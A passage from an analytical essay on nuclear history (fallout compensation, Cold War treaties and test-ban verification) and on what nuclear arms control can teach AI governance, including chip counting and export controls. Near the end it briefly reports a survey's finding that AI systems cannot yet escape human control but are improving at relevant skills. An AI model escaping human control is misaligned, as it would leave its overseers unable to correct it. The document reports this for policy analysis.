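The treaty did nothing for people whom fallout had already harmed. To win damages, they had to meet the courts' more-likely-than-not standard. Experts apply it by estimating the probability of causation, the chance that radiation caused a particular person's cancer. Let *ERR* be the excess relative risk, meaning the extra risk from radiation divided by the risk without it. Then

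probability of causation = *ERR* / (1 + *ERR*).

If 100 people in a group would have got a cancer anyway and radiation adds 50 cases, *ERR* is 0.5, and the chance that radiation caused any given case is 50 out of 150, or 33%. That chance exceeds 50% only when radiation has more than doubled the risk.

The table applies to a woman born in 1951 who later developed thyroid cancer. It uses the National Cancer Institute's estimates of the dose to her thyroid from the Nevada tests and assumes an excess relative risk of 7.7 per gray, which a 1995 analysis found for people exposed to radiation as children.

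| Where she grew up | Milk she drank | Dose (gray) | *ERR* | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. George, Utah | Goat's | 2 | 15.4 | 94% |
| St. George, Utah | Cow's | 0.3 | 2.3 | 70% |
| St. George, Utah | None | 0.04 | 0.31 | 24% |
| Los Angeles | Cow's | 0.003 | 0.02 | 2% |

Her case could depend on what she drank as a small child, which nobody wrote down. Across the whole country, fallout caused 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, compared with about 400,000 that the same people would have got anyway. The average probability that fallout caused a given cancer is therefore 11%, far too low for a court. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that this formula can understate the probability, because it misses people who would have got cancer eventually but got it earlier because of the radiation.

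Nearly 1,200 people who had lived near the Nevada site, or their survivors, sued the government. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah ruled for the plaintiffs in 10 of 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned his decision three years later, ruling that the law protected the government from being sued over such policy decisions.

Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), which compensates people without requiring proof that the tests caused their illness. A claimant has to show only that she spent enough time in a listed place during the tests and later developed a listed disease. For most people downwind of the tests, the requirement is now a year between 1951 and 1962 in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico or certain counties of Arizona and Nevada. The payment is $100,000, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page.

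A presumption like this is cheap to administer and spares sick people a trial they would probably lose. But the list includes common cancers, such as those of the colon and lung, so the government must be paying many people whose illness had nothing to do with fallout. It also pays nothing to someone with the same disease who lived just across a county line. As a compromise, workers in Britain's nuclear industry can get part of the full payment when the probability of causation is as low as 20%. That matches the money to the evidence better, but it requires a dose estimate for every claimant, and nobody measured the doses of families in Utah the way employers measured those of their workers.

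RECA lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived and widened it in July 2025. The Justice Department (2026) announced that by 17 November 2026 the government had received more than 67,000 claims under the new version, approved more than 14,000 and awarded over $1 billion. The claims period closes again at the end of 2027, according to Tuba City Regional Health Care's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. Stone (2025) criticises these expiry dates for leaving survivors unsure whether Congress will renew the programme. A bill introduced in the House in August 2026 would extend the programme by 15 years, according to the Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

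The Marshall Islanders, who received the highest doses, are not among RECA's downwinders. *Radiation Doses and Cancer Risks in the Marshall Islands* (Simon, Bouville and colleagues, 2010) estimated that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among some 25,000 islanders, on top of about 10,600 from other causes. That is 1.6% of the total, but the study put the share at 55% for the people on Rongelap in 1954, which is high enough to meet even a court's standard of proof. A separate tribunal handled the islanders' claims, but by the early 2000s it didn't have enough money to pay its awards in full, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In 2010 the US Supreme Court turned down the islanders' petition for more money.

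## Treaties built on near misses and forecasts, 1962 to 1987

Supporters of the test ban could point to measured exposure in milk, bones and teeth. Little evidence of that kind supported the other main nuclear agreements of the period. In the table, SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for anti-ballistic missile, and INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces.

| Agreement | What it did | Relevant harm before signing | What governments relied on |
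|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Linked Washington and Moscow by teletype | An American pilot shot down in the Cuban crisis | Near miss |
| Outer Space Treaty, January 1967 | Banned nuclear weapons in orbit | None | Forecast |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Barred more countries from getting the bomb | No nuclear attack since 1945 | Forecast |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Required warnings about accidents and some missile launches | Plutonium scattered by two bomber crashes | Near misses and forecast |
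| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Banned mock attacks on ships | Collisions, and a bomber crew killed | Near misses |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, May 1972 | Limited missile defences and froze launcher numbers | None | Forecast |
| Threshold Test Ban, July 1974 | Capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | Occasional leaks of radioactive dust | Mainly neither |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | None | Forecast, perhaps near misses |

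Two bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed, one at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and the other near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in several of the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The official history in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) mentions neither crash. It justifies the agreement by calling it "conceivable" that a malfunction, a human failure or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any such incident, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could create a risk of war.

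Of these treaties, the Outer Space Treaty responded to the least harm. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), the United States proposed international checks on space objects in early 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite. For years the Soviet Union would not agree to keep weapons out of space unless the United States also closed some of its foreign bases. It dropped this condition after the test ban, and in October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons out of space. The treaty followed three years later.

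### Near misses as evidence

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. It can reveal a weakness before that weakness does serious harm, as the stuck valve in Ohio could have done before the accident at Three Mile Island. But people have to judge how close the event came to disaster, and they often disagree.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Eight months later the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, which Kennedy (1963) called a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". Like the poisoned elixir, the crisis led to action on an existing proposal. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* notes that preliminary discussions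 began in 1954, and that both countries' draft disarmament treaties of early 1962 had provisions on accidental war.

Nobody knew in 1963 how close the Cuban missile crisis had come to nuclear war. American officials learned only in 1992 that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. In 2002, they learned that a Soviet submarine harassed by American destroyers had carried a nuclear torpedo. Most historians who once thought that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been in control of events no longer think so.

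The fact that no crisis led to nuclear war is weak evidence about how high the risk was. If five crises had each carried a one in five chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all five would still have been 33%.

Naval encounters were easier to assess because there were so many. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. An American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the sea, killing its crew. By then the United States had proposed talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 1972 agreement set rules for keeping a safe distance, banned mock attacks, and had the two navies meet every year to review incidents. In 1985 the American navy secretary said that incidents were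 "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that the navies were still holding the meetings in May 2021.

By contrast, one of the most alarming near misses had no public influence on the treaties of the 1980s. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles, as Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022) describes. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. The Soviet government kept the incident secret, and the public heard about it only in the 1990s.

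### The dispute over Able Archer

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In an unusual response, the air forces of the Soviet Union and its East European allies in the Warsaw Pact stopped nearly all flights except intelligence missions, and Soviet units moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in reply.

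American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict". A presidential advisory board reviewed the files in 1990 and strongly disagreed. It thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, and that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because the board's staff had access to all the American intelligence files.

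The board didn't have access to the other side's files. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, later used archives from across the Warsaw Pact and found no sign that its leaders had feared an attack or considered striking first. East German officers knew the script of Able Archer in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Czechoslovak intelligence report on the exercise was barely a page long. Supporters of the war-scare account also emphasize RYaN, a Soviet project to detect a coming attack from signs such as full car parks and the relocation of blood banks. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that the KGB didn't settle on its 292 indicators until 1986.

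Miles is convincing about the leaders. His evidence is weaker on what might have happened at lower levels of command, and many Soviet military records remain closed. Intelligence that the US government released in 2021 suggests that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. If so, an American alert might have led to a dangerous exchange of alerts even though nobody in the Kremlin expected an attack, but there is no good way to estimate how likely that was.

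An event that leaders believe was a near miss can influence policy even if it wasn't one. A week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that someone should assure the Soviets that America had no intention of attacking. In June 1984 he read a summary of the Soviet actions and called them "really scary". In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up risk reduction centres, and their agreement, *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), cites the danger of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". But the INF Treaty can't have originated in Able Archer, because Reagan had already proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981.

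### Kennedy's forecast

Asked on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a test ban, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted" by the thought that without one there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25" such countries. He added that a newcomer wouldn't need an advanced weapon, since ten or fifteen tests might produce a bomb two or three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

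China tested a bomb in 1964, which made the forecast more believable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. The five countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Kennedy's numbers were much too high. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built one without a test. There are nine nuclear powers today. But Kennedy was forecasting what would happen if countries failed to act, so the treaties might have kept the number low. The forecast might also have been bad because it counted countries that could build a bomb, many of which didn't want one.

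Both explanations are probably partly right. Sweden had done serious work on a bomb and gave it up around the time it signed. American pressure and protection also did a lot to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building bombs, so the treaty was not the only cause of restraint. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced that it was leaving. As with the recombinant DNA guidelines, it is hard to tell how much the early action prevented.

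### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal *Science*. They forecast a harm that nobody had observed. Nuclear bombs would set fire to cities and forests, and the smoke would spread around the northern hemisphere within a week or two, absorbing sunlight high in the air before the light could warm the ground.

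They calculated the area that a list of explosions would burn, then the tons of smoke produced, and then how much light the smoke would block and the temperature below it. For many wars of several thousand megatons, they found that sunlight would fall to a few per cent of normal and that land temperatures could drop to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could cause severe cooling if the bombs fell on cities, because the cooling depended more on what burned than on the total yield.

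The climate model treated the atmosphere as a single average column of air, with no winds, no seasons and no oceans to keep the coasts warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model that included them. In their model, northern land temperatures in summer fell by about 12°C, which would still ruin harvests but was closer to a nuclear autumn than a nuclear winter. More recent models have made the danger look worse again in one respect. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it so high that the cooling would last about a decade.

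Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much smoke a burning city would produce and how much of it would rise too high for rain to wash it out. Nobody can run an experiment to find out. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than like nuclear war, because its damage would come through uncertain and complex disruptions to global systems. If that is right, forecasts about AI may be as hard to check as forecasts of nuclear winter.

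Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, said years later that the nuclear-winter studies had been a great stimulus to act. Recollections like this are weak evidence, and he had other reasons to act, including the Chernobyl accident, which he cited at the time as a warning about nuclear war. American policy did not change in response to the same forecast. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing plans, including missile defence.

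### What satellites could count

Which weapons the two governments agreed to limit depended heavily on what each could see of the other's arsenal, rather than on fear of war. The Soviet Union distrusted foreign inspectors, but by the 1960s both countries had satellites that could photograph the other's territory. In July 1969, before SALT began, the American government set up a Verification Panel to work out whether it could monitor an agreement.

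Missile silos were well suited to limits because they are large concrete holes that take months to dig and can't be moved. Submarines with missiles were also countable, because they came out of a few known shipyards and had a visible hatch for every launch tube. Under Article V of SALT I, in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, each side checks compliance by "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant satellites. Mobile land-based missiles were harder to count, so the American negotiators wanted to ban them. The Soviets refused, and SALT I left them out.

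It also left out bombers and warheads. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, both countries could therefore keep expanding their forces by putting several separately targeted warheads on each missile. The United States had 1,054 long-range missiles on land, and at first each carried one warhead. By the mid-1970s it had replaced 550 of them with a model that carried three. This raised the number of warheads on these missiles from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding a missile or breaking the agreement.

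The INF Treaty was easier to check in one way, because it banned a whole class of missiles. A single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation, without inspectors having to count the rest. But mobile missiles are easy to hide, so the treaty also needed inspectors on the ground. Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader to accept them.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban of 1974 required each country to estimate the size of the other's underground explosions from the shaking they caused thousands of kilometres away, which was harder than counting. Seismologists make these estimates by comparing the signal with those from explosions of known yield.

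In the 1980s the American government judged that its estimates of Soviet test yields were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. A test at the 150-kiloton limit could therefore appear to be anywhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. The sceptics described in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* concluded that nobody could verify the limit.

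That is too pessimistic, because a country that cheats usually wants to do it more than once. If the errors are random, a test at 225 kilotons has about a one in eight chance of appearing to be within the limit. Ten such tests have about a one in a billion chance of all appearing to be within it.

Systematic errors are worse, since they push every estimate in the same direction. American seismologists had mostly calibrated their methods in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that transmits it well, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to a failure to correct properly for this difference. The Reagan administration had made such a claim that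 year, calling several tests a "likely violation". About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When seismologists applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit, as one would expect if both countries tested up to the limit but not beyond it.

Combining three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield could reduce it to about 1.3, so a 150-kiloton test would measure between 115 and 195 kilotons. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), they had to agree on a verification system before they could ratify the treaty, which entered into force in 1990.

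The limit could have been far lower. A seismic station in Norway had clearly detected a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, and by the late 1980s nearly all experts thought they could monitor a 10-kiloton limit even if a country tried hard to cheat. Nixon and Brezhnev had failed to agree on new limits for missiles and wanted something to sign at their summit. Harm from larger tests was not the reason for choosing 150 kilotons.

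### What governments gave up

If these agreements were meant to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, they failed for more than twenty years. By the usual estimates, the world had about 33,000 warheads in 1963, 39,000 in 1968 and 64,000 at the peak in 1986 (or about 70,000, counting retired ones). Between 1967 and 1986 the American stockpile shrank, although no treaty required it to, and the Soviet stockpile grew roughly fivefold. Without the treaties the total might have risen faster, but nobody can say by how much.

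Governments also tended to give up what they valued least. The United States said in 1963 that it had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It had no plans to build more land-based launchers when SALT I froze their number, according to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing. It closed its only missile-defence site in 1976, within months of finishing it, even though the ABM Treaty allowed the site to stay open.

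The same briefing has a reasonable answer to this criticism. Perhaps the Soviets hadn't meant to build more launchers either, but now they couldn't build them for five years without breaking the agreement. Such a promise can become valuable if building more launchers later becomes attractive. The INF Treaty did require a sacrifice from the Soviet Union, which destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, many of them nearly new, while the United States destroyed fewer than 900.

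### Cost and mutual vulnerability

Cost is a rival explanation for some of these agreements, so near misses and forecasts may get too much credit. Missile defence was extremely expensive, and the other side could defeat it more cheaply by adding warheads, which helps to explain the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev's strong wish to spend less on weapons in the 1980s helps to explain some of the Soviet concessions on INF. But cost doesn't explain the hotline or the Incidents at Sea agreement, which saved almost no money, or why both countries kept buying warheads after SALT I.

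The other explanation is mutual vulnerability. By about 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so extra missiles added little safety. But an effective missile defence might have tempted its owner to strike first, or pushed its rival to build more missiles. This probably best explains why the two governments limited defences strictly in 1972 and offensive weapons only loosely. It explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty less well, since the nuclear powers had the simpler motive of stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

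The claim that both countries were vulnerable was itself a forecast, since neither had suffered a nuclear attack, but it needed much less theory than nuclear winter did. People knew what one small bomb had done to Hiroshima and could work out with simple arithmetic what a thousand larger ones would do. The negotiators of the treaties of 1963 to 1987 didn't wait for new harm, but they had seen what the weapons could do in 1945.

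## What nuclear controls could count, and what AI offers instead

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and left out warheads, which neither could count that way. An agreement on AI would also need something to count, and the main dispute about the nuclear comparison is whether such a thing exists.

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by the problem they address. Some, such as the studies of the 1940s by Ord and by Zaidi and Dafoe, are about how to handle a powerful technology in its first years. Others are about rivalry between states. A third group covers possible models for international agreements and institutions, often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The newest group draws on the regulation of nuclear power, for example by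 proposing that AI developers be required to show that certain risks are below a set limit.

Her main finding is that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ a lot. It supplies vocabulary, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. It also supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. And because American officials once seriously proposed giving a UN agency the world's uranium mines, people find it easier to discuss equally bold plans for AI.

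This is true, but it is a low standard. Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, which left out most people who think the comparison is worthless. Borrowed nuclear terms can also mislead. Mutual assured destruction depended on each side knowing roughly what the other's missiles could do. Knowing how close a rival is to a decisive AI system, or whether sabotage would stop it, is much harder.

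### The case against the comparison

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear technology and AI both need scarce physical inputs, but argue that they have no other important similarities. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors know what to look for. But an AI model that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate mode for the second task. Companies also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, and governments built two. Once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples).

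Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get, and Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such input. Another difference is that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a mediocre AI model gives it only a mediocre advantage. AI therefore has no obvious moment of "going nuclear" for a treaty to forbid, though they allow that superintelligence might create one.

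Inspectors can also detect the tiniest traces of nuclear materials, as Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

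Gibbons (2026) adds in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear weapons and AI cause harm differently. A president who orders a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model causes harm only if other people use it maliciously. She still finds the comparison helpful in one respect, because in both cases one person's decision can endanger millions.

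In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter. They worry that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dynamics. Their comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on counting, because the number of warheads would be a poor guide to the severity of a nuclear winter. Similarly, the number of chips would be little help in judging how much AI-written disinformation had damaged an election.

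The critics exaggerate how sharp the nuclear line is. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. To make typical reactor fuel, a plant removes 115 of the other atoms from every 140, leaving one uranium-235 atom in 25, or 4%. Removing almost all of the remaining 24 gives bomb-grade uranium. So a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and its operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to do the rest.

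The line works because governments agreed on one and inspectors can measure which side of it a sample is on. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium will get nearly the same number. Governments could draw a line for AI too, perhaps based on test results or the computing used in training, but AI has no measure of danger that reliable. The objection about copying is even harder to answer.

### Counting chips

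The best reply to the critics is that the most capable models need large numbers of specialised physical chips that very few companies can make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary and cite large-scale smuggling of chips to China. Even so, the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than uranium's.

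*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) works out how inspectors might count the specialised chips used to train AI. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and he limits his argument to training that uses thousands of these chips. His model is the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. Countries declare how much material they have and where it is, and inspectors check by counting and weighing containers, taking samples, and leaving seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly enough for one bomb.

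In Baker's version, every advanced chip has a unique identifier and its owner reports where it is. Inspectors then pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so they have a 95% chance of detecting the cheating. If only 100 chips are missing, that chance falls to 26%. Moving 100 chips from each of ten such centres wouldn't help the cheat, because 300 checks at each centre would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Sampling is therefore likely to detect large diversions but not small ones, which is acceptable if dangerous training needs thousands of chips.

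This catches only chips that somebody has declared. To find others, Baker suggests monitoring what the chip factories buy, measuring how much their machines produce, and checking what leaves the site. Owners could still leave out chips sold before the accounts began. The IAEA had a similar difficulty in North Korea, where its first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. Plutonium carries physical evidence of its history, but a chip in a warehouse looks the same whatever its owner has done with it.

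Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. Baker relies on Yonadav Shavit's proposal for chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors could compare the log with the training the developer said it had done, ideally without seeing the developer's secrets. Nuclear inspectors used a low-tech version of this under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, when they counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the design.

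Baker concludes that governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI agreement to ones that nuclear inspectors have already handled. The number of inspections seems manageable. The IAEA carried out 2,900 in 2019, and when Baker wrote there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, not all of which had advanced chips. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University puts the IAEA's current work at about 3,000 verification activities a year, across more than 1,300 facilities. But Baker's conclusion depends on preparations, above all the development of secure and affordable ways to check the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed six layers of verification, which cover the large-scale use of models as well as their development.

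### How good the nuclear record is

Afina and Lewis call the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" at safeguarding, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. But Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones, and that its ordinary inspections missed them. Still, no country is known to have acquired a bomb while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although seven tried.

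The rules changed after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Part of its secret programme had operated in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". Dozens of countries then accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples there. So governments tightened nuclear inspections even though Iraq had not built a bomb or harmed anyone with one.

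Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. But he finds only one country, Iran, that seems to have pursued a weapon while the protocol applied to it, so the system has hardly been tested. The history of nuclear inspections is more useful as a guide to how inspections grow. The IAEA's first system covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can extend quickly when they want to.

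Panda and McKeon (2026) observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear verification tend to mix two kinds. The IAEA checks activity within a country to make sure that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check on each other. A chip agreement between the United States and China would probably need both at once, with accounts as detailed as the IAEA's in the two countries that have the most to hide from each other. The nuclear powers never accepted anything like that for their own weapons material.

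Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. Two cases support them. The two sides in the test-ban talks never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and New START expired in February 2026 although its inspection methods had worked. Baker concedes that nuclear governments saw clear demonstrations of the danger before they let inspectors in, while some AI risks are still speculative. Counting chips doesn't require measuring harm, but governments may not accept inspectors until something has frightened them.

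Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas draws three lessons from nuclear history. One supports this advice, since it holds that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Another is that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon. The third is that complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly are bound to fail sooner or later. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea of "normal accidents" after Three Mile Island. An accurate count of chips wouldn't prevent such accidents, and Maas thinks promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate because many military uses of AI will remain prone to them.

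Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict what countries do with AI than what they have. They suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea agreement so that governments give notice of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. This is a good idea, and probably easier to negotiate than inspections. But a government checking whether a rival had announced all its training runs would need to know about the rival's chips, so even these critics' proposal would work better with a count of them.

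### Rented chips and downloaded models

American export controls originally covered shipments of chips, which left Chinese companies free to rent computing from data centres in other countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect four days later. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS also extended the licence requirement to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned buyers.

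Plutonium from a reactor in Malaysia has to be moved before it can be used in a bomb in Beijing, but a chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Beijing without moving. An inspector who confirmed that the chip was where its owner had declared it would not learn who was using it. A useful record would have to list customers as well as chips, and customers can conceal their identity by renting through other companies. Renting does give regulators one advantage, because a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas smuggled plutonium can't be disabled remotely.

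The rule is also closer to Horowitz and Kahn's cartel than to arms control. The United States imposed it without China's agreement, so it gives neither country the right to inspect the other.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and an ordinary gigabit connection can download it in a little over two hours. American companies already use downloaded Chinese models, and neither government could recall those copies.

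| | Bomb-grade material | Advanced chips | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Very few companies | Anyone can copy them |
| How inspectors could find it | Radiation and traces | Factory records, identifiers and visits | No reliable way |
| Use from another country | No | Yes | Yes, after a download |
| Amount that matters | A few kilograms | Thousands now, probably fewer later | One copy |

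Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so counting chips mainly helps control who can build the next frontier model. Even that control weakens with time. Designers have learned to make bombs with less plutonium, but physics limits how far they can go. Nobody knows of a similar limit near the efficiency of today's AI methods. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Any fixed threshold, including the computing thresholds that some laws already use, would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to catch. Lowering the threshold each year would cover more and more ordinary businesses.

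Governments could count chips, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that this wouldn't contain AI for long. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that the real question is what to do with that time. A chip agreement would also give governments time, and they would face the same question.

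## Why AI's effects on whole populations are hard to measure

Governments could use that time to find out how much harm AI is doing, but this is difficult. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They attribute the evidence dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. They also warn that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work.

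Some harms are already well documented. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people made without their consent. Hackers, some linked to governments, use it in cyberattacks. But Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the scams and images are. They found real cases of AI-assisted manipulation, though not widespread ones.

Other risks are much less certain. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems couldn't yet escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills. They found no effect on overall employment and some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations such as writing. Early studies suggested that relying on AI can weaken people's critical thinking.

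The survey, published in February 2026, covers research from before December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date. It reports that AI-generated content sometimes matches human writing at changing people's beliefs. Four months later, researchers reported that AI had beaten champion debaters.

### Counting incidents

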